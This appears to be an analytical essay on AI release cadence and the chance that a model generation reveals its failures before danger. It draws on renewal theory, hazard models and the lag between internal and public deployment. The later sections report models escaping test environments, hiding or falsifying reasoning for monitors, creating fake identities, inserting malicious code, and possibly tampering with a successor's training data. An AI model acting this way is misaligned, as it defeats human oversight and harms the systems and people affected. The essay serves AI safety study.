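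More frequent releases can create a false impression of acceleration, which Epoch AI took care to rule out. Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 12 points a year and the company releases it once a year. The public model is then six months, or six points, behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. A chart of the best public model shows an extra gain of 5.5 points during the switch, although the company's models are improving no faster than before.

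In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI avoided this by drawing a straight line between each record score and the next, instead of holding the score flat until the next release. In the example, the line rises by 12 points a year both before and after the switch. Using a value from the line for every day also keeps months with many releases from counting more than months with few. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with this method as with three others, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

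### Measuring progress over several releases

A single step is also an unreliable measure of a developer's current speed, especially when releases are close together. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose measuring across several releases instead:

r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

Here C_n is the capability score of a developer's newest leading model and t_n is its release date. C_(n−k) and t_(n−k) are the score and release date of the model k generations earlier. The rate r is the average gain in score per year over those k generations. Anterola and colleagues want to know whether a company is progressing at least five times as fast as an earlier baseline, and they require the two models to be at least three months apart.

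The three-month requirement comes from OpenAI's safety policy, which describes a dangerous acceleration as one that lasts "several months". Anterola and colleagues interpret this as three. The requirement prevents one big release after a short gap from counting as sustained acceleration. They look back k generations because, if they compared only consecutive models, a company that released a generation every two months could never meet the requirement, however fast it progressed.

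They apply the formula to Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had scored 152 only 61 days earlier, so they compare it with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 in November 2025. The gain is 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. Their baseline is 16 points a year, so Anthropic was progressing 2.7 times as fast as before. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead would have given 3.3 times.

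The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of k in this example. Anterola and colleagues measure the baseline from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes a one-off jump from Anthropic's move to reasoning models. The jump raises the baseline, which makes any later acceleration look smaller. With Epoch AI's slower trend of 6 points a year as a rough substitute, the same gain would be about seven times the baseline and would cross the proposed threshold.

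### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, which would double the average capability gain per generation if release intervals stayed the same. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

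As Anthropic's progress has sped up, its public models have so far improved in more frequent steps, not larger ones. On Epoch AI's September data, the company's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. But the average interval between Anthropic's new best models fell from 96 days to 51, so the average gain from one to the next shrank slightly, from 3.4 points to 3.1.

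Much of this acceleration depends on one model, Fable 5. If the second period ends with Opus 4.8 instead, the rate is only 1.3 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone on METR's chart could show a single step up at Mythos with no change in the trend, but that the internal models METR added rule out that interpretation.

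### Mostly modest steps, with a few large ones

The overall leader changed 17 times between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and 15 of those changes added 3.2 points or less. The other two, to o1-mini and o1, added more than 6 points each and together account for about a third of the total rise.

OpenAI and Anthropic each made their largest gain since GPT-4 with their first reasoning models. OpenAI's best score rose 7.6 points with o1-mini in September 2024, and Anthropic's rose 7.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google's largest gain came before reasoning models, when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 10.2 points higher in May 2024 than Gemini 1.0 Pro had five months earlier. Its second largest, 8.4 points, came with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Each of these gains exceeded a year of progress at the previous trend of 6 points a year.

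A long wait can also produce a large step without any change in method. Google's next big gain, 7.2 points with Gemini 3 Pro, came after five and a half months without a new best model. The trend predicted 6.4 points over that time.

Greater spending on training has not reliably produced large jumps in capability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt reviewed his earlier view that much larger training runs might by then have raised the time horizon to eight hours. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, and GPT-5's time horizon was between two and four hours.

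Epoch AI's forecast allows for both modest and large steps. For a model that sets a new record in early December 2026, the trend predicts a score of 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. A model could therefore score six points above the trend, equivalent to about five months of extra progress, and still be within that interval.

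## Calculating how many generations fit, and the chance that none does

Release records show roughly how often developers release new models, but nobody knows how long the warning window is. The worked examples below therefore have to assume a length, and they are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Counting in months

Suppose a window lasts W months and a developer releases a new generation every D months. The expected number of generations in the window is W/D. For a 12-month window:

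| Months between generations (D) | Expected generations (W/D) | Chance of none, regular releases | Chance of none, releases at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 37% |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 14% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |

W/D is the average number of generations that fit in the window. If D is five months, a 12-month window holds either two generations (60% probability) or three (40%), depending on when it opens, for an average of 2.4. If D is 77 days, the average gap between Anthropic's recent Fable models, a 12-month window would hold 4.7 generations on average.

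If releases are regularly spaced, a window of length W can fall entirely between two of them only if it is shorter than the release interval D. If the window opens at a random moment, the wait until the next release is equally likely to be anything from zero to D. The chance that this wait is longer than W, leaving the window empty, is 1 − W/D. For example, if the developer releases one generation a year, a three-month window has a 75% chance of containing none.

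This assumes that when the window opens is unrelated to the release schedule. That is reasonable if the window opens when a developer's private progress passes the level at which failures become visible. But if the window opens when people first see a released model misbehave, and the model misbehaves as soon as it is released, then the window opens on a release day. The next generation arrives D months later, so a window shorter than D months contains no successor.

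Releases may also come at random times, and in the simplest version a release is equally likely on any day, however long ago the last one was. If we divide the window into n short periods, each has a W/(nD) chance of containing a release. The chance that none of them contains one is (1 − W/(nD))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−W/D) as the periods get shorter (e is about 2.718). The expected number of releases is still W/D, but even a long window has some chance of containing none, as the last column of the table shows.

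The combined release schedule of many developers can look random even if each developer's own schedule is fairly regular. *Notes on Renewal Processes* (Kaplan, 2025) proves a version of this for many independent schedules with the same distribution of intervals. Real developers sometimes time releases to answer a rival's, so they aren't fully independent, and only a few of them compete for the lead.

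The actual record lies between regular and random releases, somewhat closer to regular. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the 13 changes of leader from o1-mini to Fable 5 came 55 days apart on average. A 30-day window placed at random in that record would contain no new leader 49% of the time, compared with 46% under the formula for regular releases and 58% under the formula for random ones.

### Counting in units of capability

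Months are an awkward unit for the window if the speed of progress changes. If progress doubles in speed while the capability levels at which the window opens and closes stay fixed, the window lasts half as many months. If developers keep the same release interval, each generation adds twice as much capability and half as many generations fit. If they release twice as often, the number of generations stays the same, but people have half as long to study each model.

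In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a related effect in a paused race between two countries. In the model, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the leader has less and less time to respond to a secret advance, even with the same gap in capability.

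One can avoid this problem by measuring both the window and the steps in units of capability. Let w be the width of the window and J the size of a step, which varies from one generation to the next. E[J] means the average step size. Then:

expected generations = w / E[J]

skip probability = E[max(J − w, 0)] / E[J]

The numerator of the second formula is the average amount by which a step exceeds the window's width, where a step that doesn't exceed it counts as zero.

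The formulas can be derived by laying the steps end to end along a scale of capability, with a model wherever two steps meet, and placing the window at random on the scale. Models are E[J] points apart on average, so a window of width w contains w/E[J] of them on average. The window contains no model only if it fits entirely inside a single step. It can't fit in a step smaller than w. In a step larger than w, it fits if its lower edge falls in the first J − w points. The skip probability is the total length of these stretches divided by the total length of the scale. Dividing both lengths by the number of steps gives the second formula.

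Mathematicians study problems like this in *renewal theory*, the branch of probability that deals with events separated by random gaps, such as the arrival of buses. The lecture slides *More advanced renewal theorems* give the distance from a random point to the next event. If F(x) is the probability that a gap is no larger than x, and μ is the average gap, the probability that the distance is at most y is:

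(1/μ) ∫₀ʸ [1 − F(x)] dx

The skip probability is the chance that this distance is greater than w, which gives the same formula as the argument about steps on a scale. The two formulas for months are special cases. If every step has the same size J, the skip probability is 1 − w/J, or zero when w is larger than J. If step sizes follow an exponential distribution, which corresponds to releases at random times, it is e^(−w/E[J]).

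The calculation requires each step to be an independent draw from the same distribution, so that a large step doesn't make another large one more or less likely. The window's position must be unrelated to the models' positions, and the sequence must have run long enough for its starting point not to matter. If every step is a whole number of points, models can have only certain scores, so the results are exact for a window in a fixed position only if its width is also a whole number.

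The assumption about the window's position is the most likely to be wrong. If AI reaches the danger level through another change of method, like the move to reasoning models, the window will lie where steps are unusually large, and the true skip probability will be higher than the formula gives. If a developer deliberately takes smaller steps as it approaches the danger level, the probability will be lower.

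### A few large steps can matter more than the average

Suppose nine steps in ten add 1 point, one step in ten adds 6 points, and the window is 3 points wide. The average step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 points, so the window contains 3/1.5 = 2 generations on average.

Only the 6-point steps are long enough to skip the window, and each is 3 points longer than the window is wide. The numerator of the skip formula is therefore 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the skip probability is 0.3/1.5 = 20%. Counting gives the same result. A hundred typical steps cover 150 points, and each of the ten large ones contains 3 points where the lower edge of the window could fall without any model landing inside it, for a total of 30 points out of 150.

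If every step were 1.5 points, the window would always contain two generations, so the skip probability would be zero. With the unequal steps, the average is still two, but two is the least likely result. The window contains three generations 54% of the time, none 20% of the time, one 14% of the time and two 12% of the time.

Large steps matter so much because they take up more of the scale. They are a tenth of the steps in the example but cover 40% of the distance, so a randomly placed window has a 40% chance of beginning inside one. Similarly, a passenger who reaches a bus stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. In Kaplan's example, gaps are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1. The average gap is 1/2, but the average gap that a random visitor lands in is 2/3.

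For a given average step, unequal steps can make a skip more likely than equal steps would, but never less likely. Someone who knows only the average will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

The steps between overall leaders on Epoch AI's index show how large this effect can be. The 13 steps from o1-mini to Fable 5 averaged 2.5 points, but two of them were 6 points or more. If future steps were drawn from the same 13, the results would be:

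| Window width (ECI points) | Expected generations | Skip probability | Skip probability if all steps were 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 21% | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 8% | 0 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the skip probability for a 3-point window comes from o1-mini and o1. Without them it falls from 21% to 1%, so the estimate is fragile. The estimated skip probability for a 7-point window is zero only because none of the 13 steps was that large. Steps by a single developer can be larger, like Google's 10.2-point gain in 2024.

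### The chance that a generation shows its failure

A model can fall inside the window without failing visibly, for instance because it conceals its misbehaviour or never encounters a situation that would reveal it. If each of the n generations inside the window has an independent probability q of failing visibly, the probability that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ.

If people have a 30% chance of seeing a failure in each generation (q = 0.3), independent of the others, the chance that they see none in four generations is 0.7⁴, or 24%. They would need nine generations to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one.

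When the number of generations is uncertain, the probability of no visible failure is an average over the possible numbers. In the example with steps of 1 and 6 points, that probability is 54% if q is 0.3, which includes the 20% chance that there is no generation to observe. With equal steps of 1.5 points, the window always contains two generations, and the probability is 49%. The two results differ by only 5 points, although the skip probabilities differ by 20, because the unequal steps also produce three generations more than half the time.

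The independence assumption is probably too optimistic. Successive models from one company share training data, methods and often a base model, so something that hides a failure in one may also hide it in the next. Different companies also train their models in similar ways.

Studies of ordinary mistakes give some idea of how strong the resemblance is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average across all pairs was 42% on one collection of test results and 60% on another, about double or more what chance would predict. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. The suggested reasons are overlapping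 training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models fail in more similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways when they write programs. Even the least similar pair it highlights failed on the same inputs more often than independent models would. The two studies measured different tasks in different ways, so both results could be right.

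Measuring this kind of correlation also takes care, because two models may choose the same wrong answer just because it is tempting. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often a given pair would agree by chance. It asks each model every question five times, so the comparison includes answers a model gives only occasionally.

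A wrong answer on a test is very different from an attempt to escape human control, so none of these figures can go directly into the formula. But they make it hard to defend treating four generations as four independent chances.

Correlation between generations can change the result a lot. Suppose a company's training method is equally likely to produce models that each have a 50% chance of failing visibly or models that each have a 10% chance. Any one model still has a 30% chance of a visible failure, but the probability that none of the four fails visibly is ½ × 0.5⁴ + ½ × 0.9⁴, or 36%, up from 24% when the generations are independent. Adding more generations also helps less. With eight, the probability of no visible failure is 22%, compared with 6% when they are independent. In the most extreme case, either every model fails visibly or none does, and the probability that none does is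 70% however many models there are.

If models share a flaw, a failure in one at least helps people learn more about the others, and a correction is more likely to work on all of them.

### Generations that arrive too late

Some generations in a window are released too soon after the failure to include a correction. Suppose people need R months to understand the failure and design a correction, and a developer finalizes a model's training plan L months before releasing it. A model released less than R + L months after the failure cannot include the correction. If the failure happens just as the window opens, the expected number of generations that can include the correction is (W − R − L)/D, or zero if R + L is longer than W.

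For example, if R is four months and L is two, a 12-month window loses six months. If a developer releases a generation every two months, three of the six expected generations can include the correction. With one every six months, one of two can. Half the generations are lost in both cases, but the faster developer releases three models, rather than one, that may repeat a known failure. Those models can still provide evidence about how the failure changes with capability, but they can't show whether the correction works.

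The failure may also not appear in the first generation. Suppose a window contains four generations three months apart, each with an independent 30% chance of failing visibly, and a correction takes six months to reach a released model. Only a failure in the first or second generation leaves time to release a corrected model before the window closes. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and the chance of any visible failure is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In about a third of the cases where a failure appears, it therefore first appears too late to try a correction on a later model inside the window.

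A successor may already be in training when the failure appears. Kaplan solves a similar problem, the "race to trace", for infectious disease. An infected person passes the disease to a second person at a random moment, and doctors learn of the transmission only when the first person develops symptoms. Vaccination can still save the second person if it comes within a limited time V after infection. If X is the length of the first person's infectious period, the probability of saving the second person is E[min(V, X)]/E[X].

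The same formula applies when a developer starts a training run at a random moment between two releases and the next release reveals a failure. X is now the time between releases, and V is how long the developer can still change the new run. The chance that the failure appears in time is one minus the skip probability, with V in place of the window's width and X in place of the step size. If releases come every three months and the developer has one month to make changes, the failure appears in time for one run in three. Developers can extend V by correcting the failure in post-training, if it can be fixed there.

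### When more steps do not reduce the danger

These calculations treat every generation as a chance to learn but leave out the danger of building it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes that danger in a model of a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

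Gan separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from operating an existing model, so it grows with the time spent at each level of capability. *Step hazard* comes from creating a more capable model that nobody understands yet, so it grows with the amount of capability added. A "step" is any advance in capability, whether or not a company releases the resulting model. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroid impacts as an example of state risk, because the chance of being hit grows with time, and suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of step risk.

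In Gan's model, the hazard rate at any moment is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The hazard rate λ is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. F is the level of capability, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the state hazard at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion.

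Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Without any safety knowledge, the total is:

H = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The state hazard part is larger when progress is slower, because the world spends longer at each level. The step hazard part depends only on where capability starts and ends. If the step hazard is 0.1 per point, gaining six points adds 0.6 to H whether the company releases one model at the end or six models along the way. That gives a 45% probability of catastrophe, before counting any state hazard.

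In the skip calculation, by contrast, replacing one 6-point step with six 1-point steps guarantees that a 3-point window contains some models. People can then observe more models, but in Gan's model that alone doesn't make the advance less dangerous.

Slowing down doesn't by itself reduce step hazard, and it increases state hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if people learn nothing from safety research, delay raises the total danger at every level of research spending in the main scenario. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that if some risky technology already exists, standing still carries some risk, and the speed of progress that minimises risk is typically above zero.

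Time is valuable because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64%. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and could come, for example, from studying models already in use. But this learning accumulates by the month, so a company that releases six models in a year learns no more from them than a company that releases one.

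To see the effect of changing that assumption, suppose the step hazard across a window would give a 50% probability of catastrophe if the company crossed it in one step. If the company instead takes four equal steps, and each of the first three teaches people enough to cut all later hazard by 20%, the total hazard falls to (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³)/4, or 74% of its original value, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 40%. If people learn nothing between steps, the probability stays at 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the benefit of extra generations in this kind of model comes entirely from what people learn from them.

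The lessons must also apply to stronger models. Gan considers a company that moves its capability research to safety during a 12-month pause at the start of the period. If all the knowledge remains useful, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, from 75% to 15%. If half of it becomes useless by the end of the period, the pause lowers the probability by about 44 points. The 75% starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as a scenario rather than an estimate. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10%.

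### How far the result depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so speed cancels out of the total. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allow other relationships. In their model, the danger of developing new technology is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta). If safety policy doesn't change, the total danger of covering a given distance is then proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1.

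When ζ is 1, as in Gan's model, speed makes no difference to this total. Halving the speed halves the danger when ζ is 2, but raises it by 41% when ζ is ½. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim to know the right value for AI. Even if ζ is above 1, releasing models more often reduces the danger only if progress also slows down, because six releases in the time of one would otherwise add up to the same progress at the same speed.

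Smaller steps would reduce the danger directly if the danger of a step grew faster than its size. This could happen if testers understand a new model less well the further it is from the last one they studied. If the danger grew with the square of the step size, one 6-point step would be six times as dangerous as six 1-point steps together. Neither paper includes this effect, though it is probably what many people have in mind when they say small steps are safer.

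The expected count and the skip probability are the same whichever of these models is right, because they depend only on where the AI models fall on the scale. The chance of a visible failure doesn't change either. The choice of model does affect whether extra generations make people safer. In Gan's model, extra generations do so only if people learn something from them that they wouldn't have learned in the same time anyway, and learn it early enough to use on the next advance.

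The models can therefore lead to different policy choices. Releasing a generation every month instead of every year raises the expected count in a 12-month window from 1 to 12, but leaves Gan's total hazard unchanged. A year of safety research before the window opens adds no generations to the window, but at the rate Gan uses, it reduces all later hazard by about 64%. Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of regulation, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

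## Models used inside companies before the public sees them

A developer's own staff usually use a new model before anyone else. Outside evaluators, governments and selected customers may get it next, and the general public gets it last. Because these groups have access to different models at any given time, each can correctly count a different number of generations between the first visible failure and danger.

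GPT-6 Astra reached people in roughly the following order, starting with OpenAI's staff. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, then tested its behaviour early enough for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to include their results on release day. On 3 September OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow over the next few days.

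Insiders also know more than they could learn from using the model. In Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a researcher who often talks to AI company staff estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like the researcher and a company's chief executive. Employees know much more than outsiders about the problems their company runs into when training a model to behave well, and about how colleagues deal with them.

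### How many generations behind the public is

Let L be the release lag, the time from the start of a model's internal use to its public release. Let D be the time between successive internal generations. On average, the public is L/D generations behind the company.

Suppose a company starts using a new generation every 77 days and releases each one 60 days later. The public is then one generation behind for 60 of every 77 days and level with the company for the other 17, which averages to about 0.8 generations behind. If the company waits 120 days instead, the average is about 1.6, and the public is two generations behind more than half the time.

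The lag also reduces the number of warnings the public can get. Suppose internal models take W months to cross the warning window, a new generation arrives every D months, and the public gets each model L months after the staff do. A model at the danger level is dangerous as soon as the company starts using it, if not before. By then the public has seen an average of only (W − L)/D generations from the window, or none if L is longer than W. With a 12-month window, a new generation every three months and a four-month lag, the window contains four generations, but the public sees an average of only 2.7 of them before the dangerous model is in use.

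### Documented lags

Developers rarely announce when internal use of a model began, so outsiders have to estimate L from other dates.

| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training to release | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training to release | 2 to 9 months |
| o3 | Announcement to release | Nearly 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Finished model to release | Probably 7 weeks at most |

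The first two figures come from a comment in the online discussion *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said only that it had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, and the company had released two versions of the model since then. Both figures probably overstate the lag because they include post-training time. The figure for o3 understates the lag because OpenAI's staff had the model before the company announced it.

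Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote after the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that productivity rose so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its 2026 developer conference. Six months is how far the plans moved, although people sometimes quote it as the lag between internal use and release. Staff may have had the model for much less time than that.

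OpenAI's staff probably had the finished version of Astra for only a few weeks before its release. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Astra's training therefore continued until at least mid-July, about seven weeks before its release. Staff may have used earlier checkpoints for longer.

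Even a short lag can leave the public a generation behind. On 8 September, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company credited a group of agents using a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The lag was roughly two months or more if that was the same model, and may have been longer if it wasn't.

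Anthropic's customers were also behind its staff, since Fable 5 came out two months after the company published test results for Mythos Preview.

### Employees who doubt their best models can be released

Some models may never reach the public. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

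These sources say people at both companies are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think researchers will find a way to control the models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

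The article's two dozen anonymous sources are not a representative sample, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The article also gives no score for the internal models, so "far more powerful" could mean one generation or several. But strong unreleased models clearly exist. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another helped OpenAI solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

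If companies kept their best models to themselves indefinitely, the lag for those models would never end. The public could then see none of the generations in the window, even if their number stayed the same. Some of Mills' sources favour letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would then see some of what the model can do but might see very little of how it fails.

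### Why the gap may grow

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that the gap between internal and public models will widen if companies follow their incentives. He is concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which a company uses each model to help build a more capable one.

Part of his argument is that if progress speeds up and the release lag stays the same, the lag covers more capability. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 60-day lag amounts to 2.3 points. At twice that pace, it would amount to 4.6 points. The public would also be more generations behind if the company used the extra speed to build generations more often rather than to make each one larger.

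Patel also expects the lag to get longer, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help build the next one. Staff have to make filters against misuse, design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. They also have to train the model in skills that customers want but AI researchers don't need, such as making animated videos. Patel thinks AI is a year or two away from doing some office jobs from start to finish. A company might then also delay releases for fear that each one would provoke the public or the government, since internal use would attract less attention.

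At the same time, internal use is becoming more valuable. Patel believes the leading company would earn much more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling a little more access to its current models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he supports this with a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. By the letter's estimate, more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

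These figures suggest that Anthropic increasingly relies on its own models, but they don't show that it needs customers less. Some of that computing power trains models that Anthropic later sells, and outsiders still account for about two-thirds of Claude use.

The opposing view is that public models are only weeks behind internal ones and will stay that way. One reason to expect this is competition. The lead on Epoch AI's index has typically changed hands about every seven weeks, so a company that holds back a finished model may lose customers to a rival. The documented lags also have not clearly increased. GPT-4 took about seven months from pre-training to release, while the finished version of Astra probably took weeks to reach the public. The commenter who compiled the figures for GPT-4 and Claude thought in early 2025 that lags were stable or getting shorter.

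But that commenter also agreed with the arithmetic in Patel's argument, which is hard to dispute. The prediction that lags will lengthen is more speculative. The best evidence for it so far is the debate Mills describes.

### The case for holding models back

When a developer releases a powerful model, some users will try to misuse it. OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A determined user may eventually get past a model's safeguards through repeated requests. Delaying general release gives defenders time to prepare, which is why OpenAI gave businesses early access to Astra, as Semafor reported.

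Patel accepts that companies should take time to build safeguards, but he disagrees with those who would never release the best models. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its controls enough for public use, it shouldn't let the same model build its successor. He compares keeping the model in-house for that work to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. A model that builds its successor could pass on an unnoticed fault, for example by tampering with the successor's training data.

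Patel's reply works better for misbehaviour by the model itself than for misuse by people. A company can vet and monitor its employees but not the public, so a model that is safe for staff to use might still be dangerous to release. However, OpenAI points out that a model could take harmful actions without any malicious user, during internal development as well as after release. Holding a model back therefore reduces misuse but protects much less against loss of control, the danger at the end of the warning window.

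A public release may also reveal less than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia finds his overall case very convincing but doubts that a trouble-free period of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for recursive self-improvement.

### Unobserved generations and skipped ones

The public can't easily tell whether a generation skipped the warning window or passed through it unobserved, because in both cases publicly available models go from one side of the window to the other in a single release. One participant in *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an EA Forum discussion, points out that such jumps will get larger if companies keep releasing models at the same rate while progress accelerates.

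When a generation is unobserved, the developer's staff may have seen the model misbehave, but nobody outside the company who could intervene knows about it. Someone only has to tell outsiders what happened, and the company doesn't have to change how it trains its models. Disclosure can't help when a step skips the window, because no finished model exists at the levels in between for anyone to see fail. Smaller steps or tests on checkpoints can help in that case.

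The chance that outsiders learn of a failure depends heavily on disclosure. Suppose a window contains four internal generations, and staff have a 30% chance of seeing each one fail, independently of the others. The chance that they see at least one failure is 76%. If each failure they see has a separate 50% chance of being disclosed, outsiders have a 15% chance of learning about a failure in any one generation, and a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of learning about at least one across all four. But a company that conceals one failure will probably conceal others too. If it is equally likely to disclose everything or nothing, the chance that outsiders learn of at least one failure falls to 38%.

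Insiders can also miss failures. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Still, some failures of internal models become known. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that models escaped from test environments during internal testing. The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

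### Making internal models visible

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a team of independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI developer, with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how well models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and two months later *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had begun work.

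Embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could notice a failure in a checkpoint or in a model that never reaches the public. They would also have to be free to describe the failure to others for it to become visible. That could cause conflict, because Redwood Research says the main things employees know that outsiders don't are commercially valuable or otherwise sensitive.

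Companies could also give outsiders direct access to their internal models. *Model access for third parties* lists possible recipients, including groups that work on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It treats public access as a separate question, but describes benefits such as making more people aware of the risks and preventing a few companies from gaining too much power. Giving a government institute access would do less to prevent that concentration of power, but it would provide evidence to people who can advise a government to act.

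A simpler step is to disclose internal use. If companies published the date staff began using each generation, outsiders could calculate L directly. If they also published a capability score, outsiders could see how far behind they were. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's system card for Astra is less than a page long. The company has disclosed more about some of its tests. It simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

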